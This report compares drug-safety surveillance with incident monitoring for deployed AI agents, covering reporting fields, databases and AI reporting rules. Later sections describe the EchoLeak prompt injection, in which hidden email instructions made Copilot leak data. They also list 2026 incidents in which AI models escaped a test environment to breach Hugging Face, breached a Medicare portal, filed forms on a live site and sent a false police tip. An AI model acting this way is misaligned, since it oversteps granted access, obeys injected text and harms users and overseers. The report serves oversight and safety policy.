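# Drug-Safety Surveillance as a Model for Monitoring Deployed AI Agents

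## How medicines are watched after approval, and why the question arises for AI agents

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harms from medicines in use. It is the medical branch of post-market surveillance, the monitoring of products after approval or release. It exists because a medicine's safety is only partly known when it is approved. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Regulation and Prequalification* that clinical trials study a product in a fairly small number of selected people for a short time. Some side effects emerge only after a more varied population, including people with other illnesses, has used the product for a long time.

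Since 2021, several researchers have argued that artificial intelligence in hospital software needs the same kind of monitoring as approved medicines. The question now also arises for AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as browsing, writing files or sending messages, with little human direction.

### Why trials miss harms

Relatively few people take a new medicine before it is approved. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, reviewed the public assessment reports of 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken at least one dose before approval was 1,787 for ordinary new medicines and 333 for medicines against rare diseases.

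If nobody in a trial of that size suffers a particular harm, the result only sets an upper limit on the risk. Suppose that 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If each person's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the limit is p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to remember whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. With 3,000 people and no cases, the true rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so if a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure. With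 1,787 people the limit is about 1 in 600, and with 333 it is about 1 in 110.

Liver failure is also easier to detect, because it is rare enough for a single case to stand out. Heart attacks also happen to people who aren't taking the drug, so a trial has to show that the drug makes them more frequent, and showing a modest increase can take far more than 3,000 people.

Follow-up is also short. A 1994 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on testing standards, covers medicines for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for at least 1,000 people in total, with 300 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year, but gives no calculation behind these figures. By the rule of three, a harm seen in none of 100 people followed for a year could still affect up to 3 in 100 within that year. A harm that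 takes three years to develop would not appear in that time, however many people enrolled. Bouwman and colleagues found that 54% of the ordinary medicines for chronic use met the six-month standard and 73% met the twelve-month one, though the true shares may be higher because many assessment reports gave no usable figure. The only product in their sample that left the market for a stated safety reason was a skin gel later linked to skin cancer, which trial patients had used for at most three days.

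Trial participants also tend to be healthier than the people who will take the drug. In *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022) compared 483 trials, with 636,267 participants, against the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales. For each of 21 conditions, they estimated how many hospital admissions and deaths to expect among trial participants of that age and sex, then compared this with the number of serious events the trials recorded. The median ratio of recorded to expected events across the conditions was 0.60. Differences in how many other illnesses people had explained only part of the gap. A drug may therefore look safe in a trial partly because the frail people it would harm did not take part.

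*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by a fast route. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, with a median wait of 2.2 years before the first action. The fast route makes this an extreme group. For new US medicines in general from 2001 to 2010, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* puts the share at roughly a third. Most of these actions were new warnings. Only two of the 52 cancer drugs left the market for safety reasons, so a late discovery usually leads to a changed label.

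### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Doctors had written to journals about dangerous drugs since the nineteenth century, but it took the harm done by thalidomide for anyone to start collecting their reports. The drug went on sale in Germany in the late 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it spread to more than 50 countries. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, it harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, about 40% of whom died. Many were born with severely shortened limbs. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval for lack of safety data.

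In 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* reporting malformations in nearly 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with the usual 1.5% or so. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion. Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018) point out in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* that McBride's letter contained everything a modern report needs to connect a drug with a harm. The connection was easier to notice because the injury was so unusual. If thalidomide had instead caused a few more ordinary miscarriages, a single doctor would probably have missed it.

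Governments responded by setting up official channels for such letters. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected drug harms, in 1964. In 1968, ten countries, including Britain, the United States and Australia, founded the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring to pool their reports. The programme now has more than 170 members, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. Its shared database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of the database.

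### From report to decision

The present system goes from a report to a database, then to a signal, an investigation and a decision. An example with an invented patient shows how these stages connect and what the main terms mean.

Mrs Keller, a 67-year-old in the European Union, starts a new tablet for high blood pressure in March. In May her skin turns yellow, and the hospital finds that her liver is inflamed. This is an *adverse event*, which means any harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. If she had slipped on the stairs and broken her wrist that month, that would have been an adverse event too. The official definition in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) is deliberately this broad because nobody knows in advance which events will matter. For example, the tablet might have made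 her dizzy and caused the fall.

Her doctor finds no virus and no history of drinking, and begins to suspect the tablet. The event now counts as an *adverse reaction*, meaning an adverse event that the product is at least reasonably suspected of causing, even if this is never proven.

The doctor writes to the national regulator. The letter is a *spontaneous report*, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm from a patient, clinician, user or company. Under European rules, every such report from a doctor or patient counts as a suspected adverse reaction, even if it gives no opinion about the cause, unless the sender explicitly says the product was not the cause. The reasoning is that people do not usually write to a regulator about events they think are unrelated to the product.

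The report goes into the European database, EudraVigilance, and from there into the WHO's. On its own it proves very little, since livers fail for many reasons. But an assessor who looks at all the reports on this tablet finds fourteen cases of liver injury, when she would expect three or four based on similar drugs. This is a *signal*, which means information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. Investigators then read the fourteen cases closely, look for other explanations and search health records for unreported liver trouble in patients on the tablet. They may refute the signal or conclude that the tablet carries a known or possible risk. If they find a risk, the regulator has to decide whether to add a line to the leaflet, require blood tests, take the tablet off the market or do something in between.

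This whole sequence depends on the doctor's suspicion in May. If she had attributed the jaundice to gallstones, the database would have one fewer case, and no one would know it was missing.

### What an AI agent adds to the problem

Developers test AI systems before release, as drug companies do with medicines, and some of the same limits apply. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that many risks of general-purpose AI depend heavily on context and may appear only after deployment. They propose adverse-event reporting, like that used in medicine and transport, to learn about these risks. They also mention degradation that becomes visible only through repeated real-world use, which is especially relevant to agents because they can run for months.

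In an invented example, a forty-person firm that fits out commercial kitchens puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing and correspondence in January. The agent reads the mail, compares quotes, places orders of up to £2,000 without sign-off, and writes to suppliers and customers. It also keeps a file of notes, which it consults each morning and before each purchase. Before release, the developer tested the agent on 3,000 simulated tasks, none longer than two hours, and saw no harmful action.

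The rule of three applies here as it does to a drug. An assistant that completes 3,000 simulated tasks without a harmful action could still take one in every 1,000 tasks. At that rate, an assistant that handles 200 messages and orders a day would take a harmful action about every five working days. This estimate assumes that the simulated tasks resemble the firm's real ones and that each is independent, but 3,000 variations on a few dozen scripts are not independent. Still, this sort of harm tends to come to light. For example, if the assistant sends one customer's price list to another, someone will call the firm.

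Other harms build up over many orders, each of which looks sensible on its own. In its first week, the assistant notes that one supplier answers within the hour. That supplier gets the next order, which goes smoothly and leads to another favourable note. By May, the supplier receives 70% of the firm's orders, up from 30%. Two competitors have stopped sending quotes, and the firm pays about 6% more than it needs to, or £3,000 a month on spending of £50,000.

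The developer's tests could not have caught this, even with ten times as many of them, because every simulated task began with an empty notes file and ended before any supplier could react. The skin gel's trial likewise ended before the harm appeared. Simulating several months of work would probably expose the loop in the notes. It would be a weaker guide to how suppliers react, since simulated suppliers give up or raise their prices only if someone has thought to program them that way.

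The medical terms fit this case fairly well. The overpayment is an adverse event, even if the real cause is a rise in the price of steel. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction when the firm's bookkeeper compares the invoices with last year's and begins to wonder whether the assistant is responsible. If she writes to the developer, she has made a spontaneous report, and similar letters from a dozen other firms might amount to a signal. The weak point is that the bookkeeper may not notice a 6% overpayment, whereas Mrs Keller knew that she was ill.

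### Where the comparison came from

The physician and informatics researcher Peter Embí coined the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021, in a *JAMA Network Open* commentary on a study by IBM scientists of ways to reduce bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression. *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), an announcement from the Regenstrief Institute, which he then led, gives his definition as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. The wording closely follows the definition of pharmacovigilance, and Embí (2024) called the activity "akin to pharmacovigilance" in slides for a US government advisory committee. His main reason was that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people who use it, so a tool that helps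 in one hospital may do harm in another.

The idea has had some practical effect. After moving to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Embí and colleagues there designed a system for monitoring AI across a whole hospital. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked the system's future users what they needed, and note in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* that few such tools exist.

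Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, turned the analogy into a programme by naming five practices that AI monitoring could take over:

- **Evaluation after approval.** Hospitals would test a system again on data from other institutions, later periods and different clinical settings, and its developer would publish periodic safety updates.
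- **Case reports.** Anyone in contact with the system could file one, patients included. It would give the software version, the sequence of events and the working conditions, which automatic logs tend to leave out.
- **Shared vocabulary.** Two hospitals that meet the same fault would describe it in the same words, as drug regulators do with a common medical dictionary.
- **Assessment of cause.** A doctor may stop a drug and see whether the symptom goes away. Engineers would try to reproduce the error, then remove or swap parts of the system to find the one responsible.
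- **Publication of known harms.** Each system would carry something like a drug leaflet, with its adverse events listed by seriousness and frequency. The European scale for medicines runs from "very common", at least 1 user in 10, to "very rare", fewer than 1 in 10,000.

The paper argues by analogy and does not test whether any of the five would reveal harms sooner. Its authors say their ideas also apply outside healthcare, but work them out only for hospitals. Their examples are tools such as one Thai clinics used to detect diabetic eye disease, where the software makes a prediction and a nurse decides what to do with it. Embí, too, was writing about algorithms that advise clinicians. Neither had in mind an agent like the office assistant, which places the order itself and uses its notes in the next day's work.

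## What counts as an adverse event and what a report must contain

When Mrs Keller's doctor writes to the regulator about her jaundice, the letter becomes an *individual case safety report*, a structured record of a suspected harm in one patient. All later counting and investigation relies on these records, so any missing information is hard to recover. The current rules are in the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of an international standard, which took effect in the EU in March 2026.

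### Four elements and a suspicion

A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an event. "Identifiable" means only that a real person evidently exists, so an age group, a sex or a pair of initials is enough for the patient. The reporter may stay anonymous if the company knows that the reporter exists. A social media username alone is not enough. A statement that "twenty patients" had a reaction is also not enough, because nobody could check whether the database already includes some of them. If a case lacks any of the four elements, the company that receives it must try to obtain the missing information.

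A spontaneous report doesn't need proof of cause, since it counts as a suspicion by default. The company may add its own assessment, but must label it as such and keep the reporter's original words. In studies and patient support programmes, by contrast, the company collects whatever happens to the people enrolled, so a report doesn't by itself imply suspicion, and someone has to judge that a link is at least reasonably possible.

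Accepting reports based only on suspicion matters most for harms that nobody knows about yet. In 1961 no doctor could have explained how a sedative shortened a baby's limbs. If regulators accepted only reports with an explanation, they would mostly hear about harms that medicine already understood. But accepting suspicion also brings in many unreliable reports. FDA warns users of its public database that the patient's illness or another drug may have caused any reported event, and that nobody has verified the details. The cause is judged later, when there are more cases to compare.

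Whether an adverse event is "serious" depends on its outcome. An event is serious if it kills the patient, puts them at actual risk of death, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or involves a birth defect. Other important events can also count as serious on medical judgement, such as convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay, or the development of a dependency. A mild reaction that keeps a patient in hospital overnight is therefore serious, though a severe headache may not be. Companies must report fastest when an event is both serious and missing from the product's leaflet.

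### From a letter to a countable case

Mrs Keller might write that her eyes went yellow, her doctor might write "jaundice", and the hospital might write "hepatitis". So that such accounts can be counted, coders translate them into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which arranges medical terms in five levels. "Jaundice" and "hepatitis" are separate terms at the level analysts usually count, but both belong to a wider group of liver and bile disorders. Counting individual terms can split a real cluster, while counting wider groups can hide it among unrelated cases. The choice matters because the dictionary is very fine-grained. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) drew on 55,177 US cases that contained 9,168 different terms in 337 of the wider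 groups.

A fixed vocabulary also works badly for new kinds of harm. Medical device reports, which use their own list of problem codes, show this for software. In counts from openFDA, the US regulator's open data service, "Computer Software Problem" appears 12,372 times between late April and August 2026, and the code for "no appropriate term available" appears 14,715 times. Neither code would help anyone spot a pattern in how software fails. One reason to keep the reporter's own words is that coders can go back to old reports once a suitable term exists.

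Duplicate reports can also make a cluster look stronger than it is. In the invented example, the assessor found fourteen reports of liver injury where she expected three or four. Suppose three of the patients sent in reports and so did their doctors, which makes six reports about three people. Suppose also that a journal article describes another patient but names only the active substance. Under the guideline, a company that sells the substance must presume the product was its own unless it can rule that out, so four manufacturers each file a report on the same person. If the other four reports each describe a different patient, the fourteen reports cover only eight patients. That makes the cluster much weaker, although the expected figure probably includes duplicates too.

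Finding duplicates means looking for reports with similar patients, dates, drugs and events, but two accounts of the same illness can differ in all of these. The FDA acknowledges that many duplicates remain in its data.

### The drug-report databases

The WHO's VigiBase holds 40 million reports. The EU has its own database, EudraVigilance, and the US has the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found 32,815,201 reports in FAERS on 11 March 2026, with about two million more arriving each year. Adding these totals together would count some cases twice, because European and American cases also go to VigiBase.

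About 55% of the FAERS reports concern serious but non-fatal events, and another 9% concern deaths. Many are incomplete, with 38.5% missing the patient's age and 12.4% missing the sex. Consumers sent 48% of the reports. Healthcare professionals appear to have sent slightly more, but that category also includes reports from manufacturers.

Lakhan took these figures from the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the agency launched the same day. According to FDA, AEMS immediately replaced FAERS, the vaccine database VAERS and two databases on animal drugs and feed. It was to replace the databases for medical devices, food and tobacco in May. Together the seven databases had handled about six million reports a year.

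AEMS has replaced the older systems only in a loose sense. For drugs, FDA describes moving the data from FAERS to AEMS, whereas Lakhan describes AEMS as a new display on top of FAERS. For vaccines, AEMS shows the reports, but the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* notes that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements are unchanged. The device database, MAUDE, seems to have stayed in use past its deadline, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still describes it as updated monthly. The clearest gain for outsiders is speed, because FDA now publishes drug reports as they arrive instead of quarterly.

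### A matching report for an AI agent

Balendran and colleagues propose an equivalent report for hospital AI that starts with the people who were present. It would include the patient, the hardware and any other system that influenced the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead starts with activity logs, system documentation and information about tools.

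A report on an agent incident needs both a person's account and a log of the agent's actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But no user could reconstruct thousands of agent actions from memory.

A report must identify the model version, which takes the place of the drug's name and strength. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators could not have matched a report to that update if it named only "ChatGPT" and gave no date.

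**Surrounding software.** An agent also includes the code around the model and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The model version alone would not have revealed that change.

An agent's tools and permissions are a little like the other medicines a patient takes. The report should record each tool's name and version and what it allowed the agent to do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and altered the system until the machine no longer worked.

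A drug report gives the reason for the prescription, and an agent report should likewise give the user's request. It should quote the request word for word, because a paraphrase can hide an ambiguity.

The **length of the run** corresponds to dose and treatment dates in a drug report. Timestamps in the log would supply most of this information, but if the agent has a memory, the report also needs the date the memory began. The office assistant may start a new session every morning, but its notes go back to January.

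The **action log** should show what the agent read, what it did, how its tools responded and any reasoning it wrote down, though written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its decision. Drug reports have no equivalent, since nobody has a minute-by-minute record of what a drug did in a patient's body. Because logs contain private information, Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted version in the report and have the developer keep the full one.

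To investigate a slow harm, developers have to keep logs for longer than the harm takes to appear. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. Under such a policy, the January entries that started the office assistant's loop would be gone before anyone complained in May. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions.

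In a report on an AI agent, the **affected party** takes the place of the patient and need not be the user. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has separate counts for affected users and non-users, and it lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

A report on the office assistant might look like this, with invented details added:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
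| Reporter | The firm's bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Affected party | The firm; possibly two suppliers that lost its orders | Bookkeeper |
| Event | Purchases cost about 6% too much, or £3,000 a month (estimated); one supplier's share of orders rose from 30% to 70% | Bookkeeper |
| Dates | Began between January and May (estimated); noticed 28 May (known) | Bookkeeper |
| Suspect product | The office assistant, under its trade name | Bookkeeper |
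| Model version | Two versions, with a change on 3 March | Developer |
| Surrounding software | Notes file, consulted each morning and before each purchase | Developer |
| Tools and permissions | Reads and sends email; places orders up to £2,000 without sign-off | Both |
| Instructions | "Keep us stocked at a good price from people who deliver on time" | Bookkeeper |
| Length of run | About 100 working days and 20,000 messages and orders, with one continuous memory | Developer |
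| Action log | Complete from 28 April; before that, only emails, invoices and the surviving notes | Both |
| Other possible causes | Higher steel prices | Bookkeeper |

The bookkeeper can't fill in the technical fields, and requiring them might stop her from reporting at all. The drug rules suggest accepting her report once it identifies her, the firm, the assistant and the overpayment, then asking the developer for the rest. An identifier for the run would make those details easy to find. OpenAI already lets users include a conversation ID with their feedback, which its staff can use to find the relevant logs. The same identifier would reveal duplicates if the bookkeeper, her manager and an automatic monitor all reported the same purchases.

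None of the medical criteria for seriousness fits the overpayment. A list for agents would have to include financial loss, totalled over time, since £3,000 a month becomes £36,000 in a year.

### Where the definition comes under strain

Some harms have no identifiable victim. Suppose that a charity's agent makes a small error when explaining a housing benefit, so some eligible callers never apply. Nobody knows who they are, so under the drug rules there is no patient and normally no report. The guideline allows reports of near misses to omit the patient, such as when a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription in time. It also requires companies to tell regulators about important findings that don't come from individual cases, such as a study showing increased mortality. The charity's problem is closer to this second kind, so it could compare applications before and after the agent arrived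 and submit the result with extracts from the log. How to count a harm spread across many people is still an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but requiring an identifiable victim would exclude many of the diffuse harms that agents might cause.

Harm from an agent that did what it was told should also be reported. If a firm tells its assistant to cut insurance costs and the assistant cancels the fire policy, the developer may call this the user's mistake, but the event still belongs in the database, with the exact instruction attached so that an assessor can judge what went wrong. Drug reporting covers harm from overdose and misuse as well as harm to patients who, like Mrs Keller, took their medicine exactly as prescribed. The definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is similarly broad, covering harm from the "development,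 use or malfunction" of a system.

Reports involving several agents can follow the rule in medicine that if the reporter suspects an interaction between drugs, all of them count as suspects. FAERS marks each drug as the primary suspect, a secondary suspect or a drug that was only taken at the same time. The 215 reports that Lopez and colleagues assessed contained 1,562 pairings of a drug with an event, about seven per report. Sidhu and colleagues likewise let reporters repeat the system fields for each AI system involved and mark which one contributed most.

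It is hard to know whether another agent is involved. A doctor can ask Mrs Keller what else she takes, but the bookkeeper cannot tell whether the favoured supplier's quick replies come from a sales agent that has learned how her assistant chooses. Each developer would have a record of only its own agent's side of the exchange.

Reporting is even harder when the agent's maker is unknown. For example, a supplier might keep receiving emailed orders from an unfamiliar agent that cancels them an hour later. The drug rule for unnamed brands works because the active substance is known and only a few companies sell it, but an email doesn't narrow down the possible makers in this way. A database could still accept the report with the product marked as unknown if the supplier provided the messages, addresses and times, but someone would then have to trace the sender.

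### Tracing the product

A drug's batch number helps distinguish a manufacturing fault from a fault in the drug itself. If all eight liver patients took tablets from one batch, contamination is a likely explanation and the company can recall that batch. If the tablets came from many batches, the drug itself is a more likely cause. Medical devices carry a unique device identifier in two parts, one for the manufacturer and model and another for details such as the batch or serial number.

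A product name alone does not reliably identify a drug. Lakhan's ranking of products in FAERS counted brand names, generic names and variant spellings of the same drug separately. The arthritis drug Humira came first with 662,612 reports, but that total covered only that exact name.

An agent could also have a two-part identifier, with one part naming the developer and version and the other identifying the particular running agent and its configuration. The second part would be needed because, although copies of a model version do not vary as batches of tablets can, agents running the same version can differ in their instructions, tools and accumulated notes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft incident form already has fields for a product's EU database number, serial or batch number and software version. These would identify the office assistant as a product,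 but not necessarily the copy whose notes had drifted.

Ezell and colleagues propose storing session and model identifiers with each log, where investigators could find them but the supplier with the cancelled orders would not see them. If agents also had to show an identifier in their messages, the supplier could quote it in a report, and the developer could use it to find the run. Investigators could also match the logs of two agents involved in a dispute. But someone running a downloaded model on their own computer could remove or forge the identifier, so the scheme would be least reliable for the agents that are hardest to trace.

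### News-based collections

Most public information about AI harms comes from incident databases. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms involving AI, largely from news articles but also from public submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media. Both can include harms that a developer would prefer not to report, and harms to people who have no dealings with the developer.

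Entries in AI incident databases are publicised events, whereas each drug report describes one patient's experience. A single entry may cover one person or thousands, and the number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting. Publicity can also prompt more reports about a drug, but drug databases don't depend on it. AI incident databases are also much smaller. Balendran and colleagues give a total of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards between 2014 and their 2024 article, roughly the number of reports that FAERS receives in two days.

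News accounts also often omit the details needed to explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe the attack but don't include the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

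EchoLeak attracted attention, but newspapers are unlikely to report that a kitchen-fitting firm paid 6% too much for its supplies. The bookkeeper's case would therefore probably appear in neither collection unless she submitted it herself.

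## Who must report, to whom and how soon

The bookkeeper has no legal duty to report her firm's overpayment, and in most countries Mrs Keller's doctor isn't legally required to report her jaundice either. In medicine, the duty to report falls mainly on the company that sells the drug. AI laws also place the duty on companies, but they cover far fewer harms.

### The duty in medicine

In the United States, a federal regulation (21 CFR 314.80) gives the company 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and not listed on the drug's label. Most other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The EU's Directive 2001/83/EC sets the same 15-day deadline for all serious suspected reactions and allows 90 days for non-serious ones that occur within the EU.

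The clock starts when anyone working for the company has the four elements of a valid report. If Mrs Keller's doctor mentions the jaundice to a visiting sales representative on 1 June, the company's report is due by 16 June, even if its own physicians still think gallstones are the cause. The company can send a correction later.

Companies have a similar duty before approval. During a US trial, the sponsor has 15 days to report a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

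Doctors and patients can mostly choose whether to report, with exceptions such as US vaccine providers, who must report certain events, and Canadian hospitals, which have had to report serious drug reactions within 30 days since 2019. But most of what companies must pass on comes from voluntary reports, and many people who could report a harm never do.

### AI reporting rules in December 2026

The main rules for AI differ in what triggers a report and in whether anyone has to obey them.

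| Rule | Status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Tied to high-risk rules that now start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office if one company made both the model and the system |
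| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police |
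| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| US federal practices | Voluntary, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | Nothing binding | NIST, NSA and CISA, as well as affected parties |

**European Union.** The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Firms that use such a system must tell its provider about any serious incident they find.

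The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them. The package took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

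The amendments also change who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office now solely supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. It would therefore receive reports about an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would normally receive reports about a start-up's agent built on that same model.

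Article 55 covers the models themselves and already applies. Its deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific ones, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

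**The states.** California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "critical safety incident" can be a death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or altering its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can also be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, which counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

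Members of the public may also report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires the office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Outsiders can therefore learn far less from these summaries than from US drug reports, which the FDA publishes individually.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but leave the definition essentially unchanged. It found no incident of an agent breaking out of its limits that had clearly met that definition.

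**Federal rules.** No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). General laws cover some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. Alarming behaviour in a test may not trigger either duty.

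In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to fill some of this gap with voluntary guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence", or SI. It defines an "SI control incident" as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or weakens the operator's means of oversight. The action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

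"Uninstructed" also means that no attacker directed the action. If an agent leaks data because of hidden instructions in an email, as Copilot could have done through EchoLeak, the leak is not a control incident in its own right under the guidance. But the guidance does cover unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders, which the state laws would not cover unless they led to a disaster. Its definition is the broadest of these, but it is the only one that is not binding.

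### Testing the rules on four incidents

Several incidents in 2026 showed how these rules work in practice. For each, it helps to distinguish when it occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer told someone.

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | July | July | Public told in July; EU AI Office also notified |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | June | About August | September |
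| Anthropic model files visa forms on a live site | May and August | October at the latest | October at the latest |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That fits the law's definition, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

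OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because it caused no death, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious property damage. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding.

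The uncertainty has practical effects. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report when another of the company's incidents, known as RubyGems, came to light (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The office still knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

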